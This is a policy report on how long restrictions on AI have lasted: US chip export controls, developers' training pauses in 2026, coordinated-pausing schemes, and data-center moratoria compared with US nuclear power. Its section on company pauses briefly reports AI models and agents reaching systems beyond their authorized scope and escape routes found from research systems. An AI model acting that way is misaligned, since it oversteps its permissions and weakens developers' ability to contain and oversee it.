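Export controls are the closest existing case to a pause in compute, because they restrict who may have the chips. Unlike a general limit, though, they slow one country's compute more than the world's, because a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China can go to a buyer elsewhere. They therefore cost chip makers less than a general limit would, especially while chips are scarce, which should make them easier for a government to keep in place.

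In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later BIS widened the controls and added 13 Chinese entities involved in chip development to its trade blacklist, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

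In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the diffusion rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for destinations that posed little security risk, and restricted exports of the weights of some advanced AI models (the numbers that a model learns in training). Companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, BIS, 2025), and an under secretary told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime (*BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework*, Kirkland, 2025).

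The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that nobody had enforced it. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that during the delay, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies used.

Dropping the diffusion rule removed only the newest layer of restrictions. In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licenses under an older requirement to supply companies with Chinese parents, wherever those companies operated.

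**The H20 and H200.** Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to sell in China within the earlier limits. In April 2025 it disclosed that the US government now required a license for the H20 as well. In July it announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. The restriction had lasted about three months.

The H200 is much more powerful. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell such chips to China with a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to a case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. Sellers must show that US customers will not face delays, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers. An independent laboratory in the US must also test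 the chips. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year.

The H200 rule shows how a restriction can loosen without being repealed. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. BIS still generally requires a license for data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as it has since 2023. But it now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP of up to 21,000, more than four times that threshold. As newer chips came out, the government became willing to consider allowing sales it would earlier have refused.

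The government also gained a financial interest in these sales. On the day of the H200 rule, Trump imposed a 25% duty on foreign-made chips of this kind that pass through the US, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Chips bound for China must enter the US for testing, so they would apparently incur the duty.

At the end of September 2025, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. About six weeks later, it suspended the rule for a year. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the US agreed to this in return for China suspending its own limits on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. BIS extended the suspension when the two countries later extended their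 trade truce. The rule covers far more than AI, but its suspension shows that a rival country can get a restriction lifted, at least temporarily, by threatening restrictions of its own.

Unusually, the restriction will return automatically when the suspension lapses on January 10, 2027, unless BIS acts again. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* predicts that the outcome will depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy.

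Chinese companies that could not buy certain chips at home could rent them in Southeast Asian data centers. In November 2026, the US tightened its rules to require a license to supply any data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The new rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. It also adds a licensing requirement for Singapore and four other countries, but exempts US-owned companies from it.

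Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calls the new controls the most significant expansion of computing export controls under Trump so far. They took effect on November 19, three days after their announcement and two months before the public comment deadline. Some existing data centers have 90 days to get a license.

A scandal probably sped up the change. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Reuters describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to show it was acting, although the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Huang soon returned to his post, but the rule remained in place. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*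 (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures. What happened with the affiliates rule suggests that these could work.

| US restriction | Took effect | What happened next | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses for advanced chips to China | October 2022 | Still required | Over 4 years |
| Diffusion rule | Compliance due May 2025 | Abandoned two days before | None |
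| License for the H20 | April 2025 | Government promised licenses in July 2025 | About 3 months |
| Affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended in November 2025 | About 6 weeks |
| Remote-access rule | November 2026 | In force | Under a month by early December 2026 |

The basic restriction has survived a change of party and years of opposition from the world's most valuable chip company, though officials have repeatedly tightened and loosened the rules around it. Most of the later additions lasted only weeks or months, and one never took effect. The basic restriction may have lasted longer partly because politicians in both parties want to keep the best chips from China, but agree less on how far the US should restrict everyone else.

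The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS loosen or tighten export controls quickly, without advance notice or public comment. The H200 rule and the remote-access rule both took effect on the day they were published.

### Who can end a restriction, and how fast

| Legal form | Who can end it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president or a successor | In a day |
| Agency rule | The agency or a court | In a day for export controls, often a year or more for other rules |
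| Statute | Congress and the president together, or a court | In weeks if they agree, otherwise not at all |
| Ballot measure | Voters, a court and, in some places, the legislature | Often not before the next election |
| Treaty | Any member, for itself | After three months' notice under the 1963 treaty |

Members of Congress from both parties want to write some chip controls into law. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to bring remote access under export controls. Some senators want Congress to review licenses for advanced chips sold to China. If these measures became law, a later administration could not remove them on its own, and a trade negotiator could not offer to suspend them as easily.

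Even a statute depends on officials willing to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The ban took effect in January 2025. The next day Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he repeatedly extended the order while he sought a sale. A president who opposed an AI moratorium could try the same. Companies might still hesitate to build, because the law would remain in place and the next president could enforce it against them.

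Ballot measures vary the most in how easily legislatures can change them. In California, the legislature generally needs voters' approval to change a law that voters passed, unless the measure allows changes without it. Legislatures in many other states can amend or repeal such a law by an ordinary vote. Local limits on data centers vary just as much, and a state legislature can sometimes override them.

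A country can leave a treaty fairly quickly, even though treaties take a long time to make. The 1963 test-ban treaty has no end date, but a member may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A US president can withdraw from a treaty without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did from one on missile defenses in 2002. Diplomatic damage and fear of how rivals will respond deter countries from leaving more than the exit clause does. In an AI treaty, these deterrents would be weakest if one member thought it could gain a decisive lead by leaving. If either the US or China left, the other would have little reason to stay.

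## How long have AI companies' own pauses lasted?

AI developers' own pauses have been short. OpenAI and Anthropic announced several in 2026. Most lasted between 11 days and about a month, and each stopped only part of the company's work. Anthropic's delay of its next model may be the longest. The delay began in November and should last at least six weeks. Rival developers have never agreed to pause together.

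### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's pledge

The open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, but none announced such a pause. In May, Google said it was training a new model called Gemini, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI. A laboratory that paused alone would have given its rivals six months to catch up or pull ahead. The letter also included no specific test for when to resume.

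Anthropic had a standing promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it first published in 2023. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By June it had offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this offer "a pledge that never has to be kept".

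Even after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic halted parts of its work four times between April and November, so a company can evidently pause without having promised to. But a promise matters most when a company would rather not keep it, and we can't tell from these halts what Anthropic would do then.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses came after AI models, during tests or training, reached computer systems or parts of the internet that their developers had not meant them to reach. Several pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results.

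| Developer | What stopped | Start | End | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks | April | After about a month | Each repaired task passes a new review |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Late July or early August | After two weeks | Safer research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Before August 18 | August 28 | New safety and security requirements in place |
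| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Summer | By August 31 | Testers commit to stricter practices |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks | Summer | Mostly after several weeks | New monitoring or a manual review |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | September 20 | October 1 | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November | January 2027 at the earliest | Better security and alignment |

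OpenAI disclosed its two-week halt on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest run was still on hold then, while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest run restarted but not the date the hold began. If the hold began after July 20, when OpenAI traced that month's incident to its own AI agents, it lasted less than six weeks. On September 1, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

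News reports disagree about when the September halt began. NDTV dates the incident behind it to September 2, while IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) dates it to September 20. The later date is almost certainly right, because The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's date may be a typo for September 20.

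By August 31, Anthropic had resumed the outside cybersecurity tests and most of the reinforcement learning it had halted that summer, but some high-risk training tasks still needed a manual review or better monitoring, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The April freeze was different because it stopped staff from changing the training tasks while Anthropic rebuilt the software behind them.

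The November delay affects pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Amodei also said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

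The table leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI canceled a product, which did not in itself stop it from training other models. Anthropic likewise withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. A delayed release can therefore hurt a developer more than a short training pause, even if research continues.

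### What kept going

Neither company stopped all of its AI research. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products during its August pause, according to Fortune's report on the security changes (2026). A later Fortune article on OpenAI's research (2026) reports that experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold. Much AI progress comes from experiments, so OpenAI may have lost less progress than the halt to its largest run suggests.

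But the halts did disrupt some work. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and OpenAI's head of alignment, Mia Glaese, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. The record number of experiments does not show how large or valuable they were. Researchers might have run many small experiments because they could not run the large ones they wanted.

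Anthropic is also continuing smaller-scale research during its delay, and Amodei expects this to make up for some of the lost time. But the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If they stay in their new jobs after January, the delay could slow capability research for longer than six weeks.

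### Why the pauses are short

A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after OpenAI's halt began. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a developer with a three-month lead halted completely while its rivals kept working, it would lose nearly half its lead in six weeks and be three months behind after six months.

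Unused chips are also expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. At that rate, leaving the capacity idle would waste about $450 million in 11 days and $1.7 billion in six weeks. But a developer that stops one training run can use the chips for customers or other experiments. A narrow pause is therefore fairly cheap to keep up, while a broad one leaves fewer uses for the chips. OpenAI's broadest pause, in September, was also its shortest.

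Developers also decide when they have met their own conditions. Most of the conditions in the table call for repairs or better monitoring, which a company can finish in weeks if it assigns enough people. Matthew Barnett worried that an AI pause might last for decades if ending it required proof that a system is safe. That condition is much harder to meet, and a developer that sets its own conditions is unlikely to choose it.

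Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. But Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The disclosure doesn't show whether the work the delay was meant to allow is finished.

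Investors haven't obviously pushed for shorter pauses. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay in his essay. The rise is weak evidence of approval, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and the prospectus had already disclosed the delay. It still suggests that investors did not regard six weeks as a serious loss, though they might react differently to six months.

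### Whether they lasted long enough

A short pause may have met its purpose. A developer that stops to repair its security has little reason to wait once the repairs are done, and a longer pause might only mean that its engineers worked more slowly. During the September halt, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. They found several, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before it resumed. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training tasks for problems and put them back into use only after fixing them.

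OpenAI and Anthropic both had further problems after doing useful work during their pauses. OpenAI made repairs in August and restarted its largest run on August 28 after meeting its new requirements, but a different failure forced it to stop again 23 days later. Anthropic admits that flawed training tasks still got past its checks after the April freeze, partly because human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings.

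Independent reviewers could help determine whether a pause has achieved its purpose. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The public did not learn that training had resumed until October 23, three weeks after the restart.

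These cases are weak evidence of how durable such pauses are. Each pause that has ended did so when the developer declared itself ready, and none is a clear example of a company giving in to competitors before meeting its condition. No leading developer is yet known to have tried to hold a pause for a year. Companies also face some pressure to pause. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely.

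### How developers could pause together

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose a scheme in which one developer's discovery would stop the others as well. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside experts test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
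3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, while the others improve theirs where necessary.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest making the threshold for resuming stricter than the one for pausing. Suppose a model triggers a pause by completing 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. If its developer could resume at 19%, a trivial change would end the pause, and a slight improvement in the model would start another. A limit of 5% for resuming would make this less likely. These numbers are illustrative, since they leave the real thresholds to later research. Alaga and Schuett also expect whoever decides when to resume to need some discretion, because a test score may not show whether the safeguards are adequate.

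They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause and who can end it.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every developer's models | The auditor |
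| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

All the pauses of 2026 were voluntary, which is the kind Alaga and Schuett like least. They think a mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what is good for society and what developers might accept. An auditor would apply the same tests to every developer, and none could restart just because it was impatient.

Developers that pause together lose less ground to rivals, but coordination creates new problems. Developers whose models had passed the tests would probably want to resume before the one whose model had failed. A developer that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. One that was ahead might break the agreement if a few more weeks of training were worth more than the penalty. A pause might also cost developers billions of dollars in revenue, and a single company outside the scheme could still cause serious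 harm.

Competition law is another obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Alaga and Schuett think companies would probably avoid this problem if each made a separate agreement with a third party, such as an industry body, though they say they are not antitrust experts. In its August post, Anthropic called for a mechanism for coordinated pacing that was "lawful" as well as verifiable and effective.

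Part of the scheme happened informally in July 2026. OpenAI's public account of its incident prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. Anthropic found three incidents and then paused some of its work. This resembles the scheme's third step, except that Anthropic paused because of what its own models had done. Under the full scheme, OpenAI's discovery could have been enough to trigger Anthropic's pause.

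### Amodei's call for coordination

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, backed the general direction. ANI reported that Anthropic committed unilaterally to bringing in the evaluators and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Neither company could carry out the industry coordination alone.

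OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026). *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that they had also privately discussed creating a new safety body. Neither effort had produced a public agreement to slow down by early December.

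On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed on December 3 that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Neither milestone concerns the pace of development.

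On November 30, Amodei went further in a second essay, calling for Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety research. On the same day, OpenAI called for common standards so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems do not lose out to faster rivals.

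A required wait would apply to every US developer at once, so each would lose less ground than if it paused alone. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that small companies, unlike large laboratories, could not absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the plan a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

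Congress had not passed any of this by early December, and the companies had no common trigger for a pause or common rule for ending one. The auditors due by the end of the year could be a first step toward Alaga and Schuett's preferred version. But the published milestones don't require the companies to share an auditor, and they don't give auditors the power to order a pause, alert rival developers or decide when training may resume.

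## What happens when policy and market pressures act together?

A threatened restriction can make AI data centers more expensive to finance before any law takes effect. A fall in investment can also make restrictions easier to pass, because fewer workers, towns and investors then depend on construction. US nuclear power faced both pressures in the 1970s and 1980s, and plant construction has never returned to its earlier pace. US data centers faced both in late 2026, but construction had not measurably slowed by early December.

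### How each pressure adds to the other

Suppose a lender wants to earn 7% on a one-year loan for a data center. It sees some chance that a ban will stop the project, in which case it would earn no interest and have to sell the land and equipment. The table shows the interest rate it must charge to earn 7% on average.

| Chance that a ban stops the project | Lender would recover 80% of the loan | Lender would recover 40% of the loan |
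|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% | 14.4% |
| 20% | 13.8% | 23.8% |

A slump lowers what lenders could recover if a borrower defaulted, so they charge a higher interest rate for the same legal risk when the market is weak. That higher rate may stop a project that no law would have restricted. Companies that don't borrow also have a reason to delay projects, because uncertainty about the rules raises the value of waiting.

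A slump can also weaken the industry politically. A campaign group cited in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, yet 77% of voters on the November 2026 ballot measures chose limits. Jobs and tax revenue may protect the industry better than campaign spending. Goldman Sachs expected AI investment to make up 1.9% of US gross domestic product in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. But the largest sites employ thousands of construction workers for years and far fewer people once they open, so much of this protection would disappear if building slowed.

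Owners of existing data centers may not oppose new limits very strongly, since the limits could raise the rents they charge, as The National Law Review notes.

A slowdown can also ease both pressures. *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026) reports that the bond manager PIMCO expects borrowing costs to fall if data-center construction slows, presumably because companies would sell fewer bonds. Politicians may also soften their stance when they fear losing investment. According to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *America Just Voted Against the AI Boom*, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that a governor-elect who had campaigned for restrictions had already asked to meet the company.

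### US nuclear power after 1973

US utilities ordered about 40 nuclear reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, and they placed their last order of that era in 1978. They never finished any reactor ordered after 1973, and they canceled more than 100 in all. The reactors they started between 1966 and 1977 and later completed cost, on average, about three times the original estimates, excluding interest.

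People still disagree about whether weak demand, regulation or high interest rates stopped the industry.

Slower growth in electricity demand best explains the fall in nuclear plant orders. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to about 3%, enough to add only a third over the same period. Utilities had ordered enough plants for a doubling and no longer needed many of them. They also dropped coal plants, which nuclear regulation can't explain.

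Regulation better explains the rising cost of the reactors that were not canceled. A 1971 court ruling required regulators to carry out full environmental reviews. Regulators also kept changing the safety rules during construction, so builders had to redo finished work. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, regulators issued no new operating licenses for about a year and demanded further changes. But utilities had canceled dozens of reactors before the accident, so it did not start the decline.

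Interest rates peaked in 1980 and 1981, too late to explain the fall in orders, although utilities had already struggled to raise money in 1974. High rates did most of their damage at half-built plants. Suppose a plant costs $1.2 billion before interest and its owner spends the money in equal amounts at the end of each year. By the time the plant opens, the owner owes this much interest:

| Construction time | Interest rate of 7% | Interest rate of 14% |
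|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $0.23 billion | $0.51 billion |
| 12 years | $0.59 billion | $1.53 billion |

Doubling the construction time adds about $360 million, and doubling the interest rate adds about $280 million. Doing both adds $1.3 billion, twice the sum of the separate effects, so most of the extra cost arose only when the two came together. Avoiding the delay would have saved $1 billion of the $1.3 billion, and keeping interest rates at 7% would have saved more than $900 million. People who blame regulation and people who blame interest rates are therefore both right about the savings, which partly explains why their dispute has lasted so long.

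Financial trouble also produced new restrictions. A public agency in Washington State planned five reactors for about $4 billion, but by 1981 it expected them to cost about $24 billion. That November, voters required public approval before such agencies could borrow for large power plants. Two months later, the agency canceled two of the reactors, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds that had paid for them. A federal court eventually struck down the voters' measure, but the ruling did not revive the two reactors.

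In 1979, New Hampshire barred utilities from charging customers for unfinished plants. The state's largest utility then had to borrow more to build its Seabrook reactor, while interest rates were rising and opponents were fighting the plant's license. The utility went bankrupt in 1988, two years before the reactor opened.

Restrictions from this period lasted partly because the market was weak. In 1976 California banned new nuclear reactors until the federal government had approved a way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste. The ban is still in force 50 years later, and for most of that time few companies wanted to build there. Wisconsin repealed a similar law in 2016, after 33 years, but no company has opened a new reactor in the state since.

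In the 2000s, governments tried to restart reactor construction. Congress offered loan guarantees and tax credits, the federal regulator simplified licensing, and Georgia and South Carolina let utilities charge customers for new reactors during construction. Companies applied to build more than two dozen reactors but began only four. Cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand had made most of the others unattractive. Westinghouse, which had designed the four reactors, went bankrupt in 2017, and South Carolina's utilities then abandoned two of them that year after spending about $9 billion. Georgia's utilities finished the other two in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate.

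Their builders had started with an incomplete design, inexperienced suppliers and few workers who had built a reactor before. Governments had removed several obstacles but could not quickly bring back the skills. Even a half-finished reactor took a long time to revive. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, stopped work on its second Watts Bar reactor in 1985, resumed in 2007 and opened it in 2016.

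Data centers should be easier to restart. Companies open many of them every year and build each in one to three years, so crews keep their skills unless construction stops almost everywhere. A delay also adds less interest to a two-year project than to a ten-year one. But if the owner has already bought the chips, a year's delay uses up about a fifth of their useful life.

### The pause in Texas

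Local opposition was stopping data centers well before the midterm elections. In the second quarter of 2026, it disrupted at least 45 US projects worth about $68 billion, according to figures from the research project Data Center Watch cited in *After the midterms, Big Tech’s AI data center problem is only getting bigger* (Herrera, 2026).

On August 3, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, stopped the state's main grid from connecting new data centers and ordered an audit of the projects waiting to join it. Developers had to disclose each project's owners, finances, water use and effects on nearby communities, or risk losing access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Abbott had promoted the industry only months earlier.

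The Texas order had large exemptions. Jacobs notes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that it did not cover data centers with their own power supply or those outside the area served by ERCOT, the main grid operator. A developer could therefore avoid the pause by building its own gas plant, usually at extra cost.

Projects waiting to connect to the Texas grid had requested 474 gigawatts, about five times the grid's record demand, but most will probably never be built. The head of the state's utility commission said in June that much of this demand would not come to Texas (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*).

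Analysts disagree about how much data center capacity companies are building. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites the research firm Modo Energy, which counts 25 gigawatts under construction, 4.6 with permits, and 90 that companies have only announced or begun to study. Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill* cites a far lower estimate from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, with 4.7 gigawatts under construction and nearly 29 planned. The estimates may differ because Modo counts whole campuses and Cushman & Wakefield counts only the buildings in progress. On either count, at least three-quarters of the capacity not yet open is still at an early stage, when a new restriction could stop it most easily.

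On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers until ERCOT had completed its review. The agency resumed issuing them eight weeks later, on November 16, before that condition had been met. The audit report was not due until December 10. One of the first permits after the pause went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project.

Enforcement was also weak at first. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, campaigners found in October that some permits were still going through. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system.

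By December 3, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's questions. But KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and the developers of only six agreed. The audit may give legislators better information without doing much to reassure residents.

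### What voters restricted on November 3

Trackers counted between 41 and 47 local measures on data centers that day, depending on what they included, and voters chose limits in nearly all of them. The measures varied widely in strength:

| Place | Measure |
|---|---|
| Granville, Hubbard and Urbana, Ohio | Ban on all new data centers |
| Sunbury, Ohio | Ban on data centers above 25 megawatts |
| Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Ban on data centers whose electrical demand or peak load exceeds 25 megawatts |
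| Piqua, Ohio | Recall of the mayor and two commissioners who supported a Meta data center |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Required public hearings for large industrial projects (rejected) |

These measures apply only in the places that passed them, most of which are small. In total, fewer than 266,000 people voted on the local measures, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. Developers can often look for a site in the next county. State law may also protect projects that already have approval, so a measure's effect depends on how far along a project was when the measure passed.

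Some measures still stopped large investments. Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* reports that Sunbury's ban blocked Amazon's planned $2 billion data center. Amazon would not have started construction until 2028, so the ban won't reduce compute before then. The recall in Piqua removed Meta's supporters from office but did not itself cancel the company's project.

The state elections probably matter more. Texas, Georgia and Ohio together have more than 40% of all planned US data-center capacity, according to the investment bank Evercore ISI, and all three elected governors who favor tighter limits. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott after promising to ban all data-center approvals until the legislature passed laws to protect residents.

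Hinojosa's moratorium would be policy-locked, since it would continue until the legislature acted. She takes office on January 19, 2027, and the legislature's regular session runs until the end of May. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* describes a bill, SB 338, that a majority of the state Senate already backs. The bill would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax breaks from September 1. If it passed, the moratorium might last four months, or more than seven if Hinojosa waited for the rules to take effect. If the legislature passed nothing, its next regular session would not begin until 2029, although she could call a special session or lift the ban herself.

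The ban's reach is uncertain. Hinojosa says she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) adds that the ban's effect will depend on the legal reach of her administration's decisions. If it covers only new permits, the 25 gigawatts that Modo reports as under construction could continue.

A national moratorium is much less likely. Slade and her colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had campaigned for one, but Congress has 535 voting members. President Trump could also veto it.

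### Shares and bonds from September to December

Investors reacted to talk of a slowdown before the elections. On September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's call to slow AI development, an index of chip stocks fell almost 6%, but Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta rose. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the difference in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). He argued that if AI progress slows, hyperscalers can stop building and collect profits from the data centers they already have, while their suppliers lose orders.

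Doubt about demand pushed down data centre and cloud shares in mid-October. Kobie (2026) reports in *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* that Dell's shares fell 11% and CoreWeave's 15% after Barclays analysts said they saw no meaningful turning point in companies' use of AI.

The wider stock market rose on November 4, the day after the elections. That same day, Powell McCormick said that building data centers in the US was "going to be harder". The market fell sharply on November 5, when Nvidia lost 8% and the chip makers Micron and AMD lost about 14% each. AI stocks fell again on November 25. Nvidia lost 4.6%, and Anthropic, which had gone public only days earlier, lost 5.6% and traded well below its initial price.

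The bond market shows more clearly that much of the trouble came before the vote. In April CoreWeave sold bonds that paid 9.75% a year. By October 13, investors wanted 15% to hold its debt, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026), and by November 25 they wanted almost 18%. Almost two-thirds of the increase came at least three weeks before the elections. Investors may have expected new restrictions by then, since Texas had already paused connections, but Hinojosa's victory was a surprise, so they can't have fully anticipated it.

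Interest rates in the wider economy had also risen. Hospodářské noviny attributes the rise to inflation that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, an important oil route, and lists tougher US chip export rules among investors' worries.

Investors can insure a bond against default by buying a credit default swap. The price of this insurance reached records in late November for CoreWeave, Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX. According to *KI-Schulden* (2026), insuring $1 million of debt cost $131,400 a year for CoreWeave and $35,600 for Oracle. Alphabet's price was still low despite the record, at $9,370.

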